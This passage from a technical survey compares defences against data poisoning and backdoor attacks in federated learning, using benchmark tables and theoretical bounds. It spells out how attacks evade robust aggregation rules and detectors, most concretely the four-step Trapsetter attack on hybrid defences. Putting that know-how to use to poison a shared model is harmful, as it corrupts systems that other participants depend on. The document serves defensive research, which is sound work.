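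| Attack success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Single-shot, fixed trigger | Multi-shot, fixed trigger | Multi-shot, A3FL | Multi-shot, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4 | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Geometric median | 23.3 | 81.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100.0 |
| FoolsGold | 100.0 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
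| RLR | 0.0 | 11.3 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| Clipping to a fixed length | 0.0 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

The trimmed mean stopped the single-shot attack almost completely, but under the multi-shot attack it did worse than plain averaging. The median also failed against the multi-shot attack. An unscaled update trained mostly on clean examples looks much like an honest one, so these rules have no outlier to remove.

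Krum, by contrast, held against the multi-shot attack with a fixed trigger and failed against the single-shot one. Dao and colleagues' explanation is that scaled malicious updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum selects them. With ten clients and $f=3$, however, Krum scores each update using its five nearest neighbours, so a remote group needs at least six members for Krum to select one of them. The explanation therefore works only if malicious clients made up most of the round's clients, or if Krum ran with unsuitable settings.

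On FEMNIST, by contrast, Krum held the single-shot attack to a 0.6% success rate, but a multi-shot backdoor that used rare inputs instead of a trigger succeeded 96.5% of the time. Dao and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarise Krum as reliable against multi-shot attacks.

No robust aggregation rule in the comparison was reliable against both optimised triggers, partly because a better way of combining updates can't remove a weakness that honest training leaves in the model. IBA's trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update, because the attacker had found a pattern that the honest model confuses with the target class. RLR's 60.8% under IBA may therefore mean that RLR blocked most of what the poisoning added.

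Averaging attack success over only the final rounds can also make a defence look more effective than it was. With the fixed trigger, attack success against RLR averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds, but it had reached 100% in at least one earlier round. A model released in that round would have contained a working backdoor.

Dao and colleagues also tested methods that try to identify malicious updates. Under the fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and the backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time, more often than under plain averaging. In FLPoison, however, FLAME was one of the better defences against backdoors on the same dataset. FLPoison uses the same 20 clients in every round, while BackFed samples clients and starts the attack on a trained model. The tests don't show which of these differences matters most.

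FLDetector also did far worse than in its designers' experiments. It caught 20% of malicious updates, and 60% of the updates it flagged were honest. Sampling clients probably made it less accurate, since every client took part in every round of the designers' experiments. The figures are identical for all five attacks, so which updates it flagged seems to have depended little on what the attackers did.

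Multi-Krum was the best detector overall. Under the fixed trigger, it caught 83% of malicious updates and held the backdoor's success rate to 12.2%, but Dao and colleagues had given it the number of malicious updates in each round. Another detector, BackdoorIndicator, held the success rate of A3FL, which optimises its trigger, to 17.2%, although Dao and colleagues say that optimised triggers defeated every detector.

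### When plain averaging beats robust rules

Plain averaging did well in FLPoison, and there is a similar theoretical result. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that averaging can outperform robust rules under three conditions.

- The malicious clients corrupt only their labels and otherwise train correctly.
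- A poisoned gradient lies at most a distance $A$ from the honest average.
- Honest clients' data differ so much that $A$ is no larger, up to a constant factor, than $\xi$, the greatest distance of an honest gradient from that average.

If a share $\delta$ of the clients is poisoned, the average of all gradients differs from the honest average by $\delta$ times the distance between the poisoned and honest averages. That distance is at most $A$, so the difference is at most $\delta A$, and the squared error that remains after long training is of order $\delta^2A^2$. For a robust rule, the error depends instead on $\xi$, the differences between honest clients.

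When $A$ and $\xi$ are about equal, the remaining error is of order

$$\delta^2\xi^2 \;\text{ for the plain average}, \qquad \frac{\delta^2\xi^2}{(1-2\delta)^2} \;\text{ for the trimmed mean}, \qquad \delta\,\xi^2 \;\text{ for centred clipping}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, the values are $0.01\,\xi^2$, $0.016\,\xi^2$ and $0.1\,\xi^2$ when 10% of clients are poisoned. At 40%, the plain average has $0.16\,\xi^2$ and the trimmed mean has $4\,\xi^2$. Peng and colleagues also proved that no method that treats all clients alike can do better than order $\delta^2\xi^2$ in this case.

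The test used ten clients, one of which had flipped labels. In the most extreme split, each client held a single class. A trimmed mean then tends to discard the values needed to learn each class, because only the client with the sevens makes large changes to the parameters that recognise a seven. Plain averaging was the most accurate rule in this split on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although every rule fell short of training without an attack. When the clients held similar data, plain averaging was clearly the worst rule for the simplest model, a linear classifier of digits.

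The result doesn't extend to clients that write their own updates, since those updates can be any distance from the honest average. It also doesn't show that plain averaging is safe against backdoors. In FLPoison's tests on the digits, plain averaging kept 89.6% accuracy under the targeted attacks, slightly more than Krum, but the attackers still caused 76.7% of the errors they were aiming for.

### What share of clients could be malicious

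Most of these tests make 10% or more of the clients malicious. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that this is unrealistic. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to make 25% of its clients malicious. They put the realistic limit in large networks of devices at 0.1% of clients for attackers who corrupt data, and at 0.01% for those who write updates directly, since that requires breaking into each device.

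With so few malicious clients, simple defences worked well. When up to 1% of clients were malicious, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under most robust rules. Clipping every update to a fixed length protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it takes much less computation. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the model lost no accuracy under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean and less than five points under fixed clipping.

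Shejwalkar and colleagues also call plain averaging highly robust in practice, but their evidence is weaker. They measure damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. One malicious client that writes its own update can destroy a plain average, and with 50 clients per round and 0.01% malicious, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. The model can reach high accuracy before that round, and the measure does not capture any later drop. The paper also gives conflicting figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of ten points in the introduction and about two in the results.

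The 0.1% limit assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), breaking into 170 real clients to reach a 5% share would cost \$17,000, while adding 850 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones would give the attacker 20% for \$850. Under fixed clipping, those fake clients lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 80.0%. The share an attacker can realistically control therefore depends on how strictly a system checks who enrols.

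Later work supports part of the critique. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran attacks with devices that differ in speed and connection quality, and with malicious clients that take part only when the server selects them. Several attacks that look strong in idealised tests lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance, and results varied more between datasets. In one example, where the server samples ten of 100 clients each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 clients to have at least four selected in nearly every round.

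A server may also drop clients that reply late, which hinders slow attacks. In FLPoison, the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training. *BadSampler* (2024), however, tested a data poisoning attack within the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

The critique treats small groups of banks or hospitals differently. A single malicious member makes up 10% of a group of ten, but contracts and professional security make direct manipulation of updates unlikely. Corrupted data are the more plausible threat, but Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks using them were ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. FLPoison's 20 permanent clients resemble such a group, yet more than half of its attacks manipulate updates directly.

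Operators seem to share the sceptics' view, or at least act on it. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 offer no protection against poisoning and three offer fixed rules such as Krum or Bulyan.

### Which dynamic defences the comparisons include

| Kind of dynamic defence | Included | Left out of all three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimating thresholds or trusted clients | FLTrust and FLAME in FLPoison; FLAME in BackFed; ARC in González and colleagues' library | DDaBA, loss clustering, EnCAgg |
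| Remembering past rounds | Centred clipping, FoolsGold and DeepSight in FLPoison; FoolsGold, DeepSight and FLDetector in BackFed; centred clipping in González and colleagues' library | SafeguardSGD |
| Drawing the rule at random | None | MixTailor and the hidden pool |
| Learning which rule or weights to use | None | FedStrategist, SARA, AdaAggRL |

The evidence for defences that pick a rule at random or learn one therefore comes almost entirely from their own designers. Neither DDaBA's lead over Bulyan nor FedStrategist's narrow lead over the median has been tested in these benchmarks.

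Adapting from round to round did not guarantee success for the dynamic defences included in the benchmarks. Centred clipping was only moderately better than plain averaging under general attacks on CIFAR-10, and with similar data it let through more targeted errors. FoolsGold did worse than plain averaging against the fixed trigger in BackFed. FLTrust did best on the digits, but that may be due more to its trusted data than to adaptation.

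The benchmarks also leave out some attacks. FLPoison doesn't include PoisonedFL, and BackFed tests only backdoor attacks. Neither benchmark changes which clients are malicious during training, so they can't show how well defences that rely on memory work when attackers switch identities.

### Tuning, errors and random seeds

Researchers who benchmark defences under the same conditions still have to choose settings for each one. Zhang and colleagues followed the original papers where they could, but FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 and DeepSight failed in some tests because their settings didn't suit the new task. Some other defences needed a lower learning rate when clients' data differed. A poor result may therefore be due as much to unsuitable settings as to a weak method.

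Settings also affect how strong an attack looks. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that A3FL's original set-up sharply lowers the honest clients' learning rate when the attack starts. This shrinks the honest updates and gives the malicious ones more influence. Dao and colleagues found a separate error in A3FL's code that allowed poisoned images to have impossible pixel values. The attack became much weaker when they corrected it.

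They also tested a backdoor that splits its trigger among several malicious clients. Its designers had reported that it beat a single shared trigger, but had assumed that all the attackers take part together. When clients were selected at random, it succeeded 37.8% of the time under plain averaging, compared with 58.2% for the shared trigger.

The server's step size also affects the outcome. Dao and colleagues found that with a larger step, a backdoor takes hold faster but also fades faster once the attack stops. A small step would therefore look better in a test that stops when the attack does, while a large one might look better if the test continues for several hundred rounds afterwards.

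Even with identical settings, results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the initial model and the order of the data. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) compared defences against backdoors in systems that detect network intrusions. On one dataset, a large and statistically significant gap between two defences with three seeds disappeared with six. In another test, the attack success rate against one defence rose from 36% to 48% when the number of seeds doubled. The main result tables of FLPoison and BackFed don't report variation between seeds, so small differences in them aren't a sound basis for ranking defences. The larger reversals, such as Krum's 10.5% against the median's 59.2%, are much less likely to be chance.

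### From small classifiers to language models

FLPoison uses only two image classifiers, both already old when it appeared in 2025. BackFed supports text as well as images, with a small Transformer that classifies the sentiment of tweets and an older kind of network that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. But all of BackFed's models have fewer than 20 million parameters, and its main tables of defences cover only images. The software that Chen and colleagues released in 2026 handles images, text and tabular data.

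Neither FLPoison nor BackFed tests the fine-tuning of language models with billions of parameters, so their rankings may not carry over to it. Fine-tuning starts from a model that is already good, and ARC helped most with such a start in its designers' experiments. Fine-tuning is also close to BackFed's set-up, where the attack began after training had converged and unscaled backdoors got past most of the robust rules.

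## The argument that no defence is best against every attack

Benchmark rankings change with the attack, the dataset and the clients' data, and many researchers conclude that no defence is best against everything. Yue and colleagues, for example, write that each defence "has its own Achilles' heel". This could mean any of three things:

- No defence tested so far has done best in every test.
- No defence could do best in every possible situation.
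- No defence has the best worst case.

A defence dominates its rivals if it does at least as well as every rival against every attack considered, and better against at least one. An operator who can't predict the attack doesn't need a dominant defence and could sensibly choose the one with the best worst-case performance, even if it is never the best against any particular attack.

Test results show how much these claims differ. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten clients whose data differed, three of them malicious. The table gives the results for five older rules. The random noise was large, like the output of a broken sensor.

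| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | ALIE | Sign flipping | Random noise | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.1 | 55.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Median | 49.2 | 46.9 | 71.3 | 46.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 | 47.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 | 55.2 | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Geometric median | 60.9 | 60.2 | 72.6 | 60.2 |

No rule was best against all three attacks, because plain averaging was best against ALIE and the geometric median was best against sign flipping. But the geometric median's worst result was 13 points better than any other rule's worst result. In any finite set of tests, at least one rule must have the best worst result, so it is false to claim that no defence does.

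The lowest figure in a table reflects only the worst attack that someone tried, and a new attack can lower it. P V and colleagues also note that defences are hard to compare across studies, because researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures.

### The argument in four premises

Tests can't settle what an untested defence might achieve. The general argument that no defence could always do best has four premises.

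1. Every defence relies on some signal to tell malicious updates from honest ones.
2. For each signal, some harmful attack leaves it looking normal.
3. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also discards honest clients with unusual data.
4. The assumptions that rescue one defence are not the ones that rescue another.

Even defences described as assuming nothing about the attacker rely on a signal. Yue and colleagues note that a check on length assumes the attacker changes the length of its updates. FreqFed splits each update into frequencies, as one would a sound wave, keeps only the low ones, and averages the updates from the largest group of similar clients. According to Yue and colleagues, it implicitly assumes that attackers concentrate their changes in the high frequencies. A server that picks its rule at random needs no signal to make that choice, but the rules it picks from usually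 need one.

There is good evidence that attackers can make these signals look normal. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested SpectralKrum, which examines the main directions in which updates vary, against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. It was competitive against attacks that steer updates in chosen directions, but offered little advantage against label flipping and Min-Max, whose updates looked the same as honest ones by this measure. Yue and colleagues found that centred clipping failed completely on all three datasets against the attack that Özfatura and colleagues had built around the defence's reference point.

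Attackers can also combine methods. FreqFed withstood IPM and the Neurotoxin backdoor when all the malicious clients used the same attack, but its grouping step failed when half used IPM and half used Neurotoxin.

The word "harmful" matters in the argument's second premise because a malicious client can always look normal by training honestly, but then it does no damage. The argument therefore depends on how much damage an attacker can do while looking normal, which depends on how much honest clients differ from one another.

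### Honest clients that look like outliers

A robust rule can fail with no attacker present. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and the output of Krum are always +1 or −1. Adding clients doesn't reduce this error. With 1,001, the plain average typically lies within about 0.03 of the true mean, while the median is still off by 1.

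A stricter filter protects against more malicious clients but gives a much worse result when every client is honest. Suppose all 1,001 clients in the same example are honest, with 511 sending +1 and 490 sending −1, so that the plain average is 0.02. A trimmed mean returns 0.03 if it removes 200 values from each end, 0.51 if it removes 480, and 1 if it removes 499.

Skewed data cause a similar error. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a distribution in which most values are just above 1 and a few are much larger. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, so a server that uses the median underestimates the mean no matter how many clients it has.

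This explains why median-type rules reached only about 75% accuracy in the attack-free test on MNIST digits described earlier. Each client's update came from a single image and so reflected only one digit, and three quarters of the images showed one of the two most common digits. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that, even with no malicious clients, the median, the geometric median and Krum don't reach the best model on some simple training problems where plain averaging does.

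The trimmed mean and centred clipping did better on the digits, so not every robust rule has this drawback. Karimireddy and colleagues add that median-type rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normally distributed. They advise more caution with small batches, rare classes and language data.

### What no rule can avoid

Suppose five clients send −4, 0, 0, 0 and 4, and at most one of them is malicious. The server sees the same five numbers in each of these cases:

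| Malicious client | Average of the honest updates |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The one that sent −4 | 1 |
| The one that sent 4 | −1 |

Returning 0 is exactly right if every client is honest, but returning 1 is better if the client that sent −4 is malicious. No single answer is best in all three cases, so no defence that sees only the updates can be best in every situation, at least when "best" means closest to the honest average. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because a server that sometimes returns 0 and sometimes 1 is not reliably right in any of the cases.

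Keeping records of past rounds doesn't remove the problem either. A malicious client can invent a dataset and train on it correctly in every round. Its updates will then look exactly like those of an honest client that really has such data, however many rounds the server records. To tell them apart, the server needs outside information, such as trusted examples or knowledge of who the clients are.

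Returning 0 still gives the server the best possible worst case in this example. Its answer is then never more than 1 away from the honest average, whereas any other answer is more than 1 away from either 1 or −1. The plain average, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0 for these five numbers, so they all achieve this worst case.

The squared error of 1 is a third of the honest variance, which matches the floor given earlier for five clients with one malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues give a related limit for updates drawn at random. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is malicious and two honest updates have an average squared distance of $\rho^2$, which is twice the honest variance, there are honest data for which every aggregation rule has an error of at least

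$$\mathbb E\|\hat x-\mu\|^2 \;\gtrsim\; \delta\,\rho^2 ,$$

up to a constant factor. Here $\hat x$ is the rule's output and $\mu$ is the true mean of the honest updates. Doubling either the malicious share or the honest variance doubles the limit, and adding more clients doesn't lower it.

If at most 10% of clients are malicious and the clipping is repeated enough times, centred clipping is guaranteed to keep the error within a constant factor of this limit. In theory, therefore, no rule can improve on its worst case by more than that factor. The factor is in the thousands, though, which leaves a lot of room for improvement in practice.

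The trimmed mean also comes close to the lower bound for any rule. With 20% malicious clients, its coefficient, given earlier, is 4/3 times that bound, ignoring constant factors. The theory therefore counts against the claim that no defence has the best worst case, although these results cover only how updates are combined within a round, not a whole training run.

### Assumptions that help some defences and not others

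Outside information can make the limit matter less, but different defences need different information. FLTrust needs trusted data, worker momentum needs clients to behave consistently for long enough, and a hidden pool of rules needs to stay secret. Krum and the trimmed mean need a good estimate of the number of malicious clients.

Al-Masri's results probably show what happens when that estimate is wrong. A trimmed mean that removes three values from each end discards any extreme values that three malicious clients send, so random noise shouldn't have reduced its accuracy to 9.6%. The trimmed mean in this test almost certainly removed fewer than three from each end, whereas Multi-Krum was given the true number of malicious clients. The trimmed mean's poor worst case in the table may therefore come from the number of values it was set to remove.

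Trusted data can protect a model even when more than half of the clients are malicious, but many servers have none. *LiD-FL* proposes an alternative in which the server trains a list of shared models instead of one. In the example with five numbers, the server could then keep more than one answer, but someone would still have to choose between the resulting models.

The fourth premise is weakened by the fact that these assumptions don't conflict with one another. A group of banks could verify its members, agree on a set of trusted examples and keep the server's random numbers secret. An open network of phones may be able to do none of these. The premise only describes what operators usually lack, so a defence that used all of these might still beat every simpler one.

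### Combining defences

The most serious objection to the argument is that a server could combine several defences so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Yue and colleagues tested two such hybrids.

Hybrid-R needs a small reference dataset. In every round, the server runs each rule in its pool, applies each result to a copy of the model, and keeps the copy with the lowest loss on the reference data:

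$$F_t = \arg\min_{F\in\mathcal M}\; \mathcal L_{\text{ref}}\big(w_t + \eta\,F(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the pool and $\eta$ the server's step size. Unlike the bandits described earlier, the server doesn't have to guess which rule will work, because it tries them all.

Hybrid-NR needs no reference data. The server again runs every rule, but then combines the results with FreqFed as if they were clients' updates.

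The tests ran for 100 rounds with 30 clients, whose data differed, on three datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and phone-sensor readings for recognising physical activities. The reference set held 100 examples. Four of the six attacks were designed to do general damage (IPM, Min-Max, sign flipping and the attack on centred clipping), and the other two planted backdoors (Neurotoxin and 3DFed, which uses decoy models to mislead the server).

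Both hybrids avoided the severe failures that every other defence suffered in at least one test, though neither was best in every comparison. Their average accuracy loss across the attacks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 was well under 10 percentage points, even when 30% to 50% of the clients were malicious. They also remained effective when two groups of malicious clients used different attacks in the same round, and when the attackers switched methods between rounds. On CIFAR-10, Hybrid-R took 1.3 seconds to combine the updates and Hybrid-NR took 1.6, compared with 0.3 for Krum.

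If the server could measure the true loss perfectly with its reference data, Hybrid-R's choice in each round would be at least as good as the result of any other rule in its pool. But with only 100 examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the server will sometimes choose the wrong rule when results are close, even though it tests every rule on the same examples. Hybrid-R sometimes did worse than Hybrid-NR against Min-Max on CIFAR-10, and Yue and colleagues suggest that the server had overfitted to the reference data by reusing it so often. The best choice for one round may also lead to a worse model later.

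Like other defences that score models on ordinary examples, Hybrid-R can miss backdoors. The evaluation can miss them too, because Yue and colleagues define an attack's impact as the change in test accuracy. By that definition, a backdoor that works perfectly without affecting ordinary inputs has no impact.

### Do layers add up their mistakes?

A server could instead keep only the clients that pass several filters. Suppose each of three filters keeps 95% of honest clients and removes 60% of malicious ones, and that their errors are independent. If a client must pass all three, the server removes 94% of the malicious clients but keeps only 86% of the honest ones. If passing two of the three is enough, it keeps 99% of the honest clients but removes only 65% of the malicious ones.

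Real filters' mistakes are correlated. Several filters are likely to flag the same honest client if its data is rare, so the server may exclude fewer honest clients in total than if the mistakes were independent, but exclude the same ones every time. Yue and colleagues decided against this kind of filter because rules often disagree when clients' data differ, and sometimes no client passes them all.

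Their own hybrids don't accumulate exclusions in this way. Hybrid-R uses one rule's result per round, so an honest client loses its influence only if that rule discards it. Hybrid-NR's final step favours the largest group of similar results, so if most rules exclude a client with rare data, the combined update probably will too.

Jiang, Ma and colleagues use a filter followed by a vote, which they designed to preserve the variety of knowledge in the clients' models. But the vote covers only models that passed the filter, so it can't bring back an honest model that the filter rejected.

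### Attacks on the combination

A combination also gives the attacker a new target. Yue and colleagues designed Trapsetter with their hybrids in mind. The attacker works as follows.

1. It trains normally to estimate what the next shared model would be without an attack.
2. It tries a grid of nearby models, moving along a direction that reverses the training step and along a random one.
3. It picks the model with the lowest accuracy on its own test data.
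4. It computes updates that would move a plain average to that model, and varies their size at random between malicious clients.

The attack doesn't depend on extreme lengths, reversed signs or added noise, which the hybrids' rules detect best. Its lead of 5 to 15 points over other attacks came against Hybrid-R when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. A larger reference set reduced the damage.

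A stronger test than Trapsetter is possible. Trapsetter targets a plain average and relies on random scaling to get past the hybrid. An attacker that knew the pool could run the hybrid on its own computer and search for the update that does the most damage to the final result, as Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM do for single rules. The hybrids' good results therefore don't show that their worst case is close to the best possible.

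In *AdaBFL*, Tang, Liu and Huang (2026) argue that existing defences struggle to give balanced protection against several types of attack. They propose another combination, with three layers of defence and no dataset at the server. The server adjusts the weight of each defence algorithm during training. They prove that training converges when clients' data differ.

Wizwand's *byzantine robust federated learning*, a web page that ranks published results, puts AdaBFL first on CIFAR-10 with an error rate of 25.7%. On activity recognition, FoundationFL with the median has an error rate of 4.4%, slightly lower than AdaBFL's 4.5%. FoundationFL, proposed in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), has the server add synthetic updates to the clients' own and then apply an existing aggregation rule. On MNIST with no attack, plain averaging ranks first with an error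 rate of 1%, the same as AdaBFL's.

A gap of 0.1 points is too small to rank two defences, and the page doesn't say which attacks produced the error rates. The rankings also can't show how AdaBFL would perform if an attacker manipulated its weights, for example by making the weakest layer look the most reliable.

### Limiting harm instead of winning

An operator may reasonably care more about never failing badly than about having the best-performing defence. In Al-Masri's table, the geometric median was 7 points worse than plain averaging against ALIE but 63 points better against random noise, a trade most operators would accept.

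Al-Masri designed FedTether to avoid even the 7-point loss. The server measures each update's squared distance $e_i$ from the coordinate-wise median and converts it into a score,

$$z_i = \frac{e_i-\mathrm{median}(e)}{s},$$

where $s$ reflects the spread of the distances and is never less than half their median. It then multiplies the client's usual weight by $e^{-2\max(0,\,z_i-3)}$. A client with a score of 3 or less keeps its full weight, while one with a score of 5 keeps less than 2%. If no score exceeds 3, the result is the plain average.

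FedTether reached 68.5% accuracy against ALIE, 60.0% against sign flipping and 72.4% against random noise. The geometric median was 0.2 points better against sign flipping and random noise, but that gap is far smaller than the variation between runs. FedTether was never more than 0.2 points behind the best older rule.

FedTether protects against ALIE less than its result suggests. As the number of malicious clients grew, its accuracy stayed almost identical to that of plain averaging, falling to 56.6% when four of the ten clients were malicious. It beat the other rules by keeping the honest clients, not by stopping the attack. The malicious clients also didn't coordinate or see one another's updates, so this version of ALIE was weaker than the original.

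Al-Masri argues that an attacker who knows the defence can do only limited harm if it keeps its score below 3, because its update is then no more unusual than that of an atypical honest client. Otherwise, the server suppresses the update.

The limit is fairly loose. Because $s$ is at least half the median squared distance, an update can always be about 1.6 times as far from the median as a typical client's and keep its full weight. If three of ten clients with equally many examples sent updates this far out in the same direction, they would shift the average by nearly half that typical distance in one round. Al-Masri applies the argument only to a client acting alone and leaves coordinated attacks to future work.

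Limiting the push in each round doesn't limit the total push, since small pushes in the same direction add up. A malicious client can also gain weight by overstating how many examples it has, because the server weights clients by the number they report. If nine honest clients have 1,000 examples each and a malicious one claims 9,000, the malicious client gets half the total weight without changing its score.

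Limited movement also doesn't guarantee limited harm, as the unscaled backdoors in BackFed showed. An operator worried about backdoors would need to measure the worst case by attack success as well as accuracy, and a different defence might then be best.

The four premises therefore establish the middle claim, that no defence could do best in every possible situation, if the server sees only the clients' updates. If the server has outside information, they make a dominant defence unlikely but don't rule one out. The claim that no tested defence has done best in every test rests on the test results, not the premises. The argument doesn't rule out a defence with the best worst case, and an operator who specifies the possible attacks, the available information and the kind of damage that matters can still look for one.
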